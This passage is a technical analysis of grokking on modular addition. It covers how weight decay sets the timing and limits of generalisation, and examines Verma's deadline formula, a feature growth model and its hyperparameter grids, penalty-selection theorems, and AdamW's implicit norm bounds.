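Verma's formula gives a result inside the measured interval only if p, the share of excess squared norm lost, is between about 0.983 and 0.9994. Verma chose 0.99 to match the 99% test accuracy that counts as generalising, but the share of norm lost need not equal the share of correct answers. In the ten runs by Truong and colleagues, the fitted curves imply that only about 75% of the excess squared norm had gone when the networks reached 99% accuracy. With p = 0.75, the formula gives 0.0037, less than a quarter of the measured boundary.

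The value of κ also varies between seeds. Verma fitted it to five runs over all 20,000 epochs, then again over only the first 5,000 because the norm changes again late in some runs.

| Seed | κ from the whole run | κ from the first 5,000 epochs | Smallest λ from the shorter fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 0.0125 |
| 7 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 0.0120 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 17.9 | 0.0128 |
| 31 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.0284 |
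| 123 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 0.0268 |

Three of the five results from the shorter fits fall inside the measured interval, compared with two from the whole runs. Verma calls the calculation a calibrated consistency check, not a derivation from first principles, and does not explain why the seeds differ.

### What κ measures

Taken at face value, κ = 18.6 means AdamW removes excess norm almost 19 times as fast as weight decay alone would. Most of this factor comes from mixing units. The learning rate η applies to each update, but Verma's T and t appear to count epochs. Verma describes T as a number of steps, but 20,000 is the length of the fitted run in epochs, and the saved checkpoints span epochs 100 to 20,000. Verma's public code doesn't include the full training pipeline, but the published numbers are enough to check this.

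Verma reports a starting norm of about 200, a norm of 55.2 at the first checkpoint (epoch 100) and a final norm of 28.4. The excess over the final norm therefore fell from 171.6 to 26.8 in 100 epochs, a rate of ln(171.6/26.8)/100 = 0.0186 per epoch. Dividing this rate by ηλ = 0.001 gives 18.6, the same as Verma's κ.

Each epoch in these runs has 9 or 10 updates, so κ is about 2 per update, much closer to the 1.41 that Truong and colleagues measured for the squared norm. Converting to updates does not change the deadline of 0.0124, because κ and T are both measured in epochs and the conversion factor cancels.

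The starting norm is a more serious problem. Its value of 200 is the upper limit that Verma allowed in the fit, not a measurement. Almost all of the excess had gone by the second checkpoint, at epoch 500, so κ depends almost entirely on one checkpoint and on that limit. The same calculation would give κ = 9.8 and a deadline of 0.023 with a limit of 100, or κ = 26.3 and a deadline of 0.0088 with a limit of 400. Both deadlines lie outside the measured interval.

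Verma also applies a κ fitted at λ = 1 to weight decays about 100 times weaker. This assumes that, over this range, the rate stays proportional to λ and the norm needs to fall by the same fraction. The second assumption is doubtful, because *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports that the norm at which networks generalise depends on weight decay. At a fixed weight decay, changing the learning rate moved this norm by only about 3%, while the time to generalise varied about fourfold.

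### Run length and the measured boundary

If the boundary reflects a deadline, halving the run length T should double the smallest sufficient λ. Verma found the boundary at 0.0158 in the main sweep and at 0.0077 in later runs of 10,000 epochs with the same network, but these results can't test the prediction because Verma never states how long the runs in the main sweep were.

If they lasted 20,000 epochs, as the formula assumes, the shorter runs had the lower boundary, whereas a deadline would give shorter runs a higher one. If they lasted about 5,000 epochs, an inverse law would explain nearly all of the difference.

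With p = 0.99, the formula gives a boundary about three times too high in both cases. It gives 0.0248 for runs of 10,000 epochs, where the measured value is 0.0077, and 0.0495 for runs of 5,000 epochs, where the measured value is 0.0158. Setting p to about 0.76 would remove both errors, and that is close to the 75% implied by the runs of Truong and colleagues. The agreement could be a coincidence, given how κ was obtained, but it suggests that the form of the deadline may be right even though its calibration is wrong.

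One can also estimate the deadline without using norms. Verma's networks took 1,090 epochs to generalise at λ = 0.1, so an inverse law predicts about 109/λ epochs at other values. The smallest λ at which networks generalise within 10,000 epochs would then be 0.0109, which is much closer to the measured 0.0077. However, the inverse law predicts about 36,000 epochs for λ = 0.003, and 7 of the 40 runs at that weight decay generalised within 10,000.

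### A change of winner or a race against the clock

The lower boundary in a sweep may be the λ_MG of Theorem A1, below which the memorising solution has the lower penalised loss and further training would not help. Alternatively, the generalising solution may have the lower penalised loss at every positive λ, and the boundary only separates runs that reached that solution before training ended from runs that did not.

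The results on gradient flow show how the second reading can produce a boundary in any sweep. For a fixed run length, a small enough λ leaves the network near its first fitted solution, but a long enough run at the same λ moves it away. The result therefore depends on whether one first takes λ to zero or the run length to infinity, so the boundary moves towards zero as the runs get longer.

For modular addition, the evidence favours the view that weight decay affects how long a network takes to generalise, rather than whether it eventually does. Yongzhong Xu's long runs generalised at every positive weight decay tested, and in the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, weight decay had little effect on which solution won. Neither result proves this view, and the theorems do not cover cross-entropy loss on data that a network can fit perfectly.

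A change in the winning solution remains plausible when the training answers contain errors, though Verma's addition tables contain none. Xu, Vardi and Safran could not extend their proof to cases where the model cannot represent the right answers exactly, because even an arbitrarily small weight decay may then prevent generalisation altogether.

Training Verma's small transformer on addition for 200,000 epochs, with several seeds and λ = 0.005, would help to separate the two readings. This λ is below both of the boundaries measured for that network. The inverse law predicts generalisation after about 22,000 epochs, but if the winning solution changes below those boundaries, the networks should still be memorising at the end. Runs of the same length without weight decay would show whether the networks generalise without it.

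Networks that still memorised after 200,000 epochs might just be slow to leave that solution, so a second group should start from parameters that already contain the rule and train at the same λ. If those networks went back to memorising, slow training could not explain why the first group still memorised.

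## A model in which weight decay limits the growth of features

In the experiments so far, stronger weight decay makes networks generalise sooner, but if it is too strong, they do not generalise at all. A single process could produce both effects if networks learn the general rule gradually from the error that weight decay leaves on the training examples. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues describe such a process with two equations and compare them with several thousand training runs.

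### The neural tangent kernel

The theory tracks the neural tangent kernel, K, which describes how strongly a small change in the parameters moves the network's outputs. Each pair of outputs on the training examples has an entry in K, equal to the dot product of their gradients with respect to the parameters. The entry is large if changing the parameters to raise one output also raises the other.

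K divides into independent directions, called features here. Each feature is a pattern of outputs across the training examples, and its strength s measures how easily training can move the outputs along that pattern. For modular addition, the useful features are waves like those in the rotation rule.

The smallest example is a chain of two weights with the output w₁w₂. Its gradient is (w₂, w₁), so the feature's strength is s = w₁² + w₂². If both weights equal w, the output is w² and the strength is 2w², so the feature gets stronger as the network learns to use it. This hardly happens in very wide networks. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) proves that the kernel of a network with m units per layer changes at a rate of order 1/m, so a very wide network learns much like a linear model with fixed features.

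### The error left after fitting

Theorem 1 covers networks trained on squared error whose outputs grow by a factor c^k when all parameters grow by a factor c. A network with one hidden layer has k = 2 if it uses no bias terms, which are constants added inside the network. Write f for the outputs, y for the right answers and r = f − y for the residual, the error that remains. With very small steps on half the total squared error, gradient descent changes the outputs at the rate −Kr. Weight decay shrinks the parameters at the rate λ and therefore the outputs at the rate kλ. Together,

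dr/dt = −Kr − kλf = −(K + kλ)r − kλy.

If K stays fixed, r settles where the right-hand side is zero. In a direction of strength s, the share of the right answer that is still missing is then

kλ / (s + kλ).

With k = 2 and λ = 0.1, this share is 2% for a strength of 10, 17% for a strength of 1 and 67% for a strength of 0.1. Weight decay therefore leaves some error in every direction the task needs, and leaves the largest share in the directions the current features represent poorly. Training accuracy can still be perfect, because the right answer only needs to have the highest output.

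K cannot stay fixed, because weight decay shrinks it along with the parameters. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, worked out what this does to infinitely wide networks, where nothing opposes the shrinkage. Such a network first fits its training data, then begins to lose the fit after a time of order 1/λ, and eventually all its outputs are zero. They also trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. It followed the prediction at first but departed from it late in training, which they attribute to its finite width.

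*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks trained with weight decay can keep their outputs from decaying to zero, even in the infinite-width limit, if their scaling allows enough feature learning. More feature learning also brought the final kernel closer to the structure of the task.

### Two equations for residual and strength

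Pracher and colleagues follow a single feature that the task needs. For a network with k = 2, they describe its residual r and its strength s by

dr/dt = −(s + 2λ)r − 2λy

ds/dt = −ar − 2λs.

The first equation is Theorem 1 for one direction, with y now the size of the right answer in that direction. In the second, the coupling a measures how much correcting the residual r also strengthens the feature. While the output is too small, r is negative, so −ar is positive and strengthens the feature, while the weight decay term −2λs weakens it. A stronger feature leaves less error, so growth slows until the two terms cancel.

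Theorem 2 gives the point of balance. Setting ds/dt to zero gives r = −2λs/a, and putting this into the first equation, also set to zero, gives

s(s + 2λ) = ay.

The only solution that is not negative is

s* = −λ + √(λ² + ay).

This balance is stable. A direction that the task does not need has y = 0, so its strength fades to zero.

In this model, weight decay maintains the residual error that drives the growth of features, but it also lowers the strength at which they stop growing. Without weight decay, this error vanishes and growth stops, so the model does not explain why some networks generalise late without weight decay.

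### The strongest weight decay a feature can survive

Suppose the network generalises once the feature reaches a required strength s. Solving s(s + 2λ) = ay for λ gives the weight decay at which the feature stops growing exactly there:

λ = (ay − s²) / (2s).

At this weight decay, the feature approaches the required strength but never reaches it. With any stronger weight decay, it levels off below that strength, however long training lasts.

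Using a single required strength for the feature is a simplification, because different held-out answers may need different strengths before the right output scores higher than every other output. If most answers need a similar strength, test accuracy still rises suddenly even though the feature grows smoothly.

In the chain of two weights, if the right output is 1, then y = 1, and without weight decay the chain ends with s = 2 and a = 4. The table compares the formula, which keeps a at 4, with the exact limits for the chain.

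| Required strength | Highest λ with constant coupling | Highest λ for the actual chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The two columns differ because the coupling in the chain is 2s, which varies with s, so weight decay weakens growth as well as the feature. The chain's true equilibrium strength is 2(1 − λ), which reaches zero at λ = 1, whereas the formula for s* gives a nonzero value at every finite λ.

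More realistic networks also lose features completely. Ladewig and colleagues proved that in linear networks with one hidden layer, under a condition on the data, each pattern disappears once λ exceeds the strength of that pattern's link between inputs and outputs. With link strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, the weakest pattern disappears at λ = 0.3 and the strongest at 0.95. Ziyin and Ueda describe the same kind of limit as the point where regularisation outweighs the signal in the data. Linear networks cannot learn modular addition, but these results suggest that a formula with constant coupling tends to overestimate how much weight decay a feature can withstand.

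### Growth is fastest at intermediate weight decay

The residual usually settles faster than the feature grows. Treating it as already settled at each moment leaves one equation:

ds/dt = 2λ[ay / (s + 2λ) − s].

With a = 4 and y = 1, the equation gives these times for a feature to grow from 0.5 to 1.5. Dividing them by the learning rate gives the number of updates.

| Weight decay λ | Time to grow from 0.5 to 1.5 |
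|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 0.58 | 3.2 |
| 0.584 or more | Never |

When λ is small, the time is nearly proportional to 1/(ηλ). The same is true in linear models whose features never change, so this timing alone is not evidence that features grow. The slowdown just below the cutoff is more distinctive, because the delay in those linear models keeps falling as λ rises.

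### The assumptions

The derivation assumes squared error, plain gradient descent with small steps, and a network without bias terms or other parts that break the scaling rule. It also follows one feature as if the others did not affect it. Finally, it requires a to be positive and constant, and the scaling rule does not guarantee either property.

Pracher and colleagues defend the constant coupling by showing that, once the residual has settled, weight decay changes a only slowly. But their equations give a and s the same basic rate, 2λ, so a is slow compared with the residual but not compared with the feature. It can be treated as constant over a short stretch of the feature's growth, but probably not over all of it.

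### Evidence that the kernel changes after fitting

To see whether useful features grow during the plateau, Pracher and colleagues measured the kernel of a network with one hidden layer of 256 units while it learned addition modulo 97. They averaged the kernel over examples with the same answer to get a 97 × 97 table of how the answers relate. Wave patterns in this table became clearer between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already saturated for much of that time. This supports the idea that the kernel reorganises after fitting, but it does not show that the leftover error is the cause.

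A second experiment changed the kernel directly. The researchers trained a deeper network, recorded its 97 × 97 table, and used it as a target for 40 new networks. For the first 3,000 updates, an extra penalty pushed each new network's table towards the target. Each new network was paired with another that had the same starting weights and training examples but no extra penalty. The networks with the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for those without it.

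The two-equation system predicts this direction of change, since a feature that starts stronger needs to grow less. The experiment does not test the system in detail, because the target changes many features at once. The target also gives the network information about how the 97 answers are related, which it would otherwise have to learn from the sums.

Tian reached a related conclusion with a different analysis in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. In a network with one hidden layer, the output layer first fits the training data using random hidden features. After the output layer settles, the error signal that reaches the hidden layer is proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ when λ is small. Tian therefore describes weight decay as the learning rate of feature learning. In experiments on addition modulo 71, with 40% of the pairs used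 for training and 15 seeds, networks grokked at λ = 0.0002 but not at λ = 0.

Tian's analysis also includes the number of training examples, which the two-equation system leaves out. For addition modulo p, on the order of p log p of the p² possible pairs are enough to keep the general features available. With too few examples, the hidden layer can settle on features that only memorise. In the system of Pracher and colleagues, the amount of data could matter only through a, y or the required strength.

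### A grid of 7,560 networks

The main test maps how training ends at different learning rates and weight decays. Pracher and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on addition modulo 23, using 84 learning rates from 0.1 to 100 and 90 weight decays from 0.000005 to 0.002. Every run lasted 24,000 updates and started from the same weights, with the same 368 pairs for training and 161 for testing. They sorted the runs into four outcomes by whether accuracy exceeded 90%, and published one example of each.

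| Outcome | Training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Example η | Example λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Ends above 90% | Below 90% | 0.87 | 0.000033 |
| Grokking | Ends above 90% | Above 90% | 2.36 | 0.000118 |
| Forgetting | Passes 90%, then ends below | Not used | 1.43 | 0.00125 |
| No fitting | Never passes 90% | Not used | 28.7 | 0.00019 |

Networks memorised across a broad region where weight decay and the learning rate were both small. They grokked at larger values, and failed to reach or keep a good fit when either setting was too large. The forgetting example resembles the infinitely wide networks of Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, which fit their data and later lose the fit as weight decay shrinks the kernel.

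These categories do not require a delay, so a network that generalises immediately also counts as grokking. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) has earlier maps that separate the two cases, with delayed generalisation in a band between memorising and immediate generalisation.

### The boundary between memorising and grokking

For each weight decay, Pracher and colleagues located the boundary between the last learning rate at which the network memorised and the first at which it grokked. At weak weight decay, the boundary was close to η = 0.000109/λ. Grokking within 24,000 updates therefore required ηλ multiplied by the number of updates to reach about 2.6, at which point weight decay alone would shrink a parameter about 14-fold.

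The measured boundary was somewhat steeper than an inverse law, with a slope of −1.17 on logarithmic scales, compared with −0.90 for the curve from the two-equation system. When weight decay rises tenfold, the learning rate needed to generalise in time falls about 15-fold according to the measured slope, but only 8-fold according to the curve.

Changing the curve's constants cannot remove this difference. The formula for the required learning rate is 1/λ multiplied by a factor that grows with λ, because stronger weight decay brings the feature closer to the point where growth stops. The required learning rate therefore falls more slowly than 1/λ, so its slope cannot be steeper than −1. A slope of −1.17 would require the starting strength, the coupling or something else that the formula holds constant to vary with the settings.

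The curve was also fitted to the boundary, so it does not predict where the boundary lies. Pracher and colleagues adjusted four numbers to match 53 boundary points: the feature's starting strength, its required strength, the product ay and an overall time factor. The fitted time factor was 24.8, so growth would have to be about 25 times slower than the equations imply. The fitted required strength is only 0.03% above the starting strength, and the starting strength is already 99.9% of the highest value the feature could reach without weight decay. If these values are taken literally, the feature would be almost complete before its slow growth began, leaving very little growth to explain the delay. Pracher and colleagues state that the fitted strengths are not measurements and do not determine how much the features grow.

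They placed the other two limits in a similar way. The theory gives the shapes of the line beyond which networks stop fitting and the line beyond which the learning rate makes training unstable, but they chose the positions of both lines to match the observed outcomes. The grid also has only one seed per setting, so it gives no estimate of how much the boundaries vary between runs.

### A grid of 1,890 transformers

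The second grid used small transformers on the same task, each with one layer and four attention heads. Their bias terms, attention and normalisation all break the scaling rule that the theory assumes. Pracher and colleagues combined 42 learning rates from 0.005 to 1,000 with 45 weight decays from 0.0000001 to 0.001, and trained each network for 60,000 updates.

The outcomes had a similar layout, with memorising at weak weight decay, a band of grokking, and failure at strong weight decay or large learning rates. The boundary followed η = 0.0000169/λ with a typical error of about 11%. The product of ηλ and the number of updates therefore had to be about 1.0 instead of 2.6.

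The inverse law alone says little about the mechanism, and Pracher and colleagues did not fit the two-equation curve to the transformer grid.

### Memorising at strong weight decay

The growth model allows an outcome that the three-candidate model rules out. If λ is high enough to stop the general feature short of its required strength, but low enough for the network to fit its training data, the network should memorise however long it trains. Increasing λ could then change the outcome from memorising to grokking and back to memorising, before λ becomes too high for the network to fit the data.

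Theorem A1 rules out such a band. As λ rises, the winner's complexity cannot increase, so the memorising solution, the most complex of the three, cannot win again after the generalising one has won.

In the first grid, the fitted limits leave a narrow gap of this kind. The feature cannot reach its required strength above λ = 0.00070, and networks stop fitting above about 0.00084. Only three of the 90 weight decays lie between these values, and Pracher and colleagues do not discuss how the runs at those three ended.

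The lower edge of the gap is also doubtful because it coincides with the upper end of the range of weight decays that Pracher and colleagues chose for the fit. The highest weight decay on their grid within that range is about 0.00068. The curve has no finite value at or above its cutoff, so a fit that includes this point could not place the cutoff below it. The gap may therefore reflect the range chosen for the fit.

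More seeds and more closely spaced values of λ between 0.0006 and 0.0009 would show whether the band is real. The runs should also last several times longer, since the model predicts very slow growth just below the cutoff, and a slow run that ends too early would look the same as one that can never generalise.

### Selecting a solution and growing one

In Verma's Theorem A1, the generalising solution has a fixed loss and complexity, and weight decay only determines whether it wins. In the growth model, the generalising solution does not exist when the network first fits its data. Memorising is a stage on the way to generalising, and weight decay determines how quickly and how completely the generalising solution forms.

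| Question | Three fixed candidates | Growing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Why do networks memorise at low λ? | Memorising has the lowest penalised cost | The feature has had too little time to grow |
| Would longer training help there? | No | Yes, at any positive λ below the cutoff |
| What happens as λ approaches the upper limit? | Nothing until the winner changes | The feature weakens and grows more slowly |
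| What happens just above the limit? | The network collapses | The network may still fit its training data |

The long runs at weak weight decay in the previous sections favour the growing feature on the first two questions. The last two remain open, and the grids are not well suited to answering them because they record only final accuracies and the times at which accuracy crossed set levels.

A better test would measure the strength of the wave features at the end of long runs with different weight decays. If the growth model is right, this strength should fall smoothly as λ rises, and the network should fail on test data once the strength drops below roughly the same value in each run. Networks that start with the complete rule should also end at the same strength as networks trained from random weights with the same λ, because Theorem 2 allows only one point of balance. If the two groups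 ended at different strengths, the network would have at least two stable solutions, and a model with one growing feature could not describe it.

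## Why the simplest predictor wins under a large penalty

A strong enough penalty outweighs the benefit of anything a network could learn from its training data. Verma proves this in Theorem B1, which covers every predictor a network can represent, whereas Theorem A1 compares only three candidates.

### Theorem B1 and its proof

Suppose that every predictor f has a training loss L(f) between 0 and L_max and a complexity Ω(f) of at least 0. Let Ω_min be the lowest complexity of any predictor, and choose a margin ε above zero. According to Theorem B1, if

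λ > L_max/ε,

then no predictor with a complexity of Ω_min + ε or more has the lowest penalised cost.

To prove this, take a predictor f₀ with the lowest complexity and compare it with any f whose complexity is at least ε higher. The penalty on f is at least λε larger than the penalty on f₀. In return, f can save at most L_max in training loss. Therefore

J(f) − J(f₀) ≥ λε − L_max > 0,

so f₀ is cheaper and f cannot be the minimiser. Verma also checked this proof in Lean.

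The theorem shows that the winner's complexity is less than ε above the minimum, and a larger λ allows a smaller ε. It does not establish whether f₀ itself wins.

### One inequality behind every threshold

The proof rests on a comparison between two predictors. If s is simpler than f, then s has the lower penalised cost exactly when

λ(Ω(f) − Ω(s)) > L(s) − L(f).

The left side is the reduction in penalty from choosing s, and the right side is the extra loss from choosing it. Theorem B1 covers the worst case, where the gap in complexity is the smallest allowed and the gap in loss is the largest possible.

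Both thresholds of the three-candidate model come from the same inequality. For the lower threshold, s is the generalising solution and f the memorising one. Both fit the training data, so the loss gap is tiny and a weak penalty is enough for s to win. For the upper threshold, s is the collapsed solution and f the generalising one, and the loss gap is almost as large as it can be. In the invented example used with Theorem A1, the loss gaps were 0.02 and 4.55 and the complexity gaps were 60 and 40, so the upper threshold is about 340 times the lower one.

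Theorem B1 can greatly overestimate the penalty needed to rule out a solution, because it compares each solution only with the simplest one. With the collapsed solution's loss of 4.57 as L_max, it rules out the memorising solution above λ = 4.57/100, or 0.046, but the memorising solution already loses to the generalising one at λ = 0.00033. For the generalising solution, the estimate of 4.57/40, or 0.114, is almost exact.

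### A version that covers cross-entropy

Verma's networks do not satisfy the theorem's first assumption. They use cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

The proof does not need an upper limit for every predictor. It needs only a finite loss L₀ for the simplest predictor and the fact that no loss is below zero. If f has the lowest penalised cost, then J(f) ≤ J(f₀), which rearranges to

Ω(f) − Ω_min ≤ (L₀ − L(f))/λ ≤ L₀/λ.

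For addition modulo 97, the simplest network has all its parameters at zero and a loss of 4.57. The winner's excess complexity is therefore at most 4.57/λ. If complexity is half the squared parameter norm, the norm is at most √(9.15/λ).

| Weight decay λ | Highest complexity of the winner | Highest parameter norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 457 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

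These limits also hold for any other network whose penalised loss is no higher than the zero network's. A run that gets stuck at a local minimum with a higher penalised loss can exceed them.

### When the simplest predictor wins outright

If complexity comes in whole steps, the simplest predictor wins at a finite λ. For example, if we count complexity in whole bits, the next simplest predictor has at least one more bit, and once λ is above L₀, no reduction in loss can offset the penalty for that bit. If several predictors share the lowest complexity, the one among them with the lowest loss wins.

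*Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) studies a rule of this kind for questions with two possible answers. The rule minimises λ times the length of a predictor's description, plus the number of bits needed to list which of m training answers it gets wrong. That list always takes fewer than m bits. With whole-bit descriptions and λ of m or more, the rule therefore picks one of the shortest predictors among those that get at least half of the training answers right. Zhu and Srebro prove that, in the worst case, this predictor's accuracy on new examples can be close to that of guessing.

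Parameter norms can take any value, so there is no smallest step. The exact condition for the simplest predictor to win is that λ exceeds

(L₀ − L(f)) / (Ω(f) − Ω_min)

for every more complex predictor f. This ratio is the loss that f saves per unit of added complexity. If it has a finite maximum, the simplest predictor wins at any λ above that maximum. If the ratio grows without limit for predictors very close to the simplest one, the simplest predictor never wins, however large λ is.

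The chain with a single weight s is an example of the second case. Its loss is ½(s − 1)² and its complexity is ½s², so moving from zero to s reduces the loss by s − ½s². The ratio of loss saved to complexity added is therefore 2/s − 1, which is 19 at s = 0.1 and 199 at s = 0.01. A small enough weight always reduces the loss by more than it adds in penalty, so the best s, 1/(1 + λ), never reaches zero.

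### Gradual and sudden collapse

The same ratio determines whether a circuit fades away or disappears suddenly. In the two-circuit model, a circuit with output strength w has a penalty of λP²w^(2/κ), where multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by c^κ. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a score of w and the other 96 answers a score of 0. Its loss is then ln(1 + 96e^(−w)), and a small w saves about 0.99w compared with no circuit at all. The loss saved per unit of complexity is therefore about

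0.99w^(1 − 2/κ) / P²

for small w, with three possible results:

- If κ is below 2, the ratio grows without limit as w shrinks, so the best strength fades but never reaches zero.
- If κ is 2, the ratio approaches 0.99/P², and the best strength falls continuously to zero at that value of λ.
- If κ is above 2, the ratio is highest at some positive strength and tends to zero for weak circuits, so the best strength jumps from a positive value to zero.

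Solving for the strength with the lowest penalised cost, with P = 1, gives these values:

| Weight decay λ | κ = 1.2 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.27 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |

For κ = 3, the jump comes at λ ≈ 1.41. Just below it, the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 42%, and just above it the best network gives every answer about 1%. The penalty depends on λ and P only through λP², so a circuit with twice the norm disappears at a quarter of the weight decay.

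The fading circuit in the κ = 1.2 column would be hard to recognise as a collapse because training accuracy stays at 100%. Its loss approaches 4.57, but the right answer still has the highest score. In this model, training accuracy can collapse only if the circuit's strength reaches zero, which requires κ of 2 or more.

A continuous collapse can also look sudden. For κ = 2, the strength drops from 2.4 to zero between λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.99. In Verma's main sweep, networks still generalised at λ = 2 and had collapsed at λ = 10, a gap much too wide to distinguish a steep decline from a jump.

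### Phase transitions in deep networks

The three cases match Ziyin and Ueda's results for linear networks with no hidden layers, one hidden layer, and two or more hidden layers. In a simplified version of their loss, every layer has the same strength b, so a network with D hidden layers has an output proportional to b^(D + 1) and a penalty proportional to b². If we write w for b^(D + 1), the penalty becomes λw^(2/(D + 1)), which is the circuit penalty with κ = D + 1.

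*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) defines the sudden kind, a first-order transition, in general terms as one in which two separate minima exist beforehand and the higher one becomes the lower at the transition. The starting point then matters, as in the chain of three weights. For κ = 3, the working circuit remains a local minimum up to λ ≈ 1.81, although the zero network has the lower total loss from 1.41.

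Ziyin and Ueda saw this dependence on the starting point in networks with two hidden layers, which they trained from random weights with a standard deviation of either 0.3 or 0.01. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, one of the two groups got stuck in a local minimum. Networks tended to reach the working solution when they started with the larger weights and the collapsed solution when they started with the smaller ones.

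The lowest penalised loss changes continuously with λ, even when the solution collapses suddenly. Ziyin and Ueda proved this for networks of any finite depth, including nonlinear ones. It holds because the old solution remains available when λ rises slightly, and its penalised loss increases by only the change in λ times its complexity. In the κ = 3 example, the penalised loss is 4.57 on both sides of the collapse, while the training loss rises from about 0.87 to 4.57.

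Their experiments with tanh networks, whose units have smooth outputs between −1 and 1, produced the same two kinds of transition with one and two hidden layers. They caution that the theory may not cover ReLU networks, whose units output zero for any negative input, because these networks are not differentiable at zero. The circuit formula does not require differentiability there, since it depends only on how outputs grow when all parameters grow together.

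Ziyin and Ueda also removed the collapse, even at high penalty strengths, by raising the parameter norm to the power D + 2 instead of squaring it. In terms of w, the new penalty is proportional to w^((κ + 1)/κ). The exponent is above 1 at any depth, so the best w shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. Theorem B1 still applies and still forces complexity down as λ grows. Collapse at a finite λ therefore depends on the form of the penalty as well as its strength.

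### Normalisation layers

A small parameter norm makes a network simple only if shrinking the parameters weakens its outputs. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. If the weights just before such a layer shrink to a tenth of their size, the layer scales the signals back up, so the network computes the same function even though the squared norm of those weights is a hundred times smaller.

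Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that penalising such weights does not make the function simpler and that λ does not affect which function is best. If every penalised weight were of this kind, a network could reduce its complexity almost to zero while keeping its memorised answers. Theorem B1 would still limit the winner's norm, but we could infer nothing from that limit about what the network computes.

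The penalty does affect training, because it shrinks the weights, and each update changes smaller weights more relative to their size. For Adam, van Laarhoven calculates an effective learning rate of η divided by the weight norm, and estimates that the norm settles at a value proportional to the cube root of η/λ. The effective learning rate is therefore proportional to the cube root of η²λ, so raising λ tenfold roughly doubles it. The paper's summary puts λ in the denominator, but that does not follow from these formulas. Very strong weight decay could therefore ruin training by making the steps too large, without selecting a simple function.

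An experiment on small photographs supported this account. Van Laarhoven trained a network with four normalised layers and reset the length of its weights to 1 after each update. The effect of λ on test error almost disappeared, except when λ was so large that the decay made up a substantial part of each update.

The objection applies only partly to Verma's transformer, which normalises the input to each block of layers and then adds the block's output to a running total. The weights that write to this total can all shrink by the same factor without changing the function, if the network also normalises the total before its output layer. But the query and key matrices, which determine where each attention head looks, come after the normalisation, so shrinking them shrinks the attention scores. The parameter norm therefore includes some weights whose overall size doesn't affect the function.

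According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, earlier work on AdamC, a version of AdamW with corrected weight decay, treats every linear layer except the output layer as normalised. Under this broader approximation, most of a network's norm would be useless as a measure of complexity.

### AdamW sets a limit instead of a price

The mismatch in the upper threshold already showed that AdamW does not find the lowest penalised loss. At λ = 1, half the squared norm of Verma's network is about 403, nearly 90 times the limit of 4.57 on the winning predictor's complexity.

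To see what AdamW does instead, write its update for one parameter as

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηu,

where u is the gradient of the loss after AdamW has rescaled it. If the gradient always points the same way, u is close to 1 or −1 whatever the size of the gradient. The parameter then stops moving when λθ = −u, at a size of 1/λ.

Xie and Li (2024) proved this in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. They assume that AdamW uses the whole training set for each update, that its learning rate never rises but adds up to infinity over time, and that it averages past gradients over no longer a span than their squares. If the parameters then converge, they reach a point where no small change can lower the training loss to first order while keeping every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ. When the loss is convex, and so has no separate valleys, this point has the lowest training loss within those limits.

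Within those limits, smaller parameters have no advantage. Training can end at a memorising solution that satisfies them even if a generalising solution has a much smaller norm, so neither Theorem A1 nor Theorem B1 describes which solution AdamW would reach.

The limits are also too loose to explain collapse at λ = 10. They allow each parameter to be as large as 0.1, and Verma's small transformer has about 820,000 parameters, so its norm could reach 91. The network that learned the rule at λ = 1 had a norm of 28.4, or about 0.031 per parameter. Some of its parameters may have been larger than 0.1, but most of the rule would probably fit within the limits.

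Random variation between batches is a likely reason for the difference. If a parameter's gradient keeps changing sign, the average of u is close to zero, and the parameter settles near that average divided by λ. A typical size of 0.031 at λ = 1 corresponds to an average u of about 0.03. If the average stayed the same at λ = 10, the norm would fall to about 2.8. This figure is only a rough estimate, because the average would probably rise as a worse fit produced more consistent gradients.

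*Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) also derives the limit of 1/λ per parameter but notes that nobody has shown that AdamW converges to such a solution. Other optimisers replace the penalty with different limits. For Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) derives a limit on how much a matrix can stretch any input. The same weight decay setting can therefore restrict different properties of a network, depending on the optimiser.

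The penalised loss is more relevant when the penalty is part of the loss that Adam minimises. Xie and Li note that if this version of Adam converges, it should at least reach a stationary point of the penalised loss, where the gradient is zero. For a generalising network with Verma's norm of 28.4, the upper threshold would then be about 4.57/403, or 0.011.

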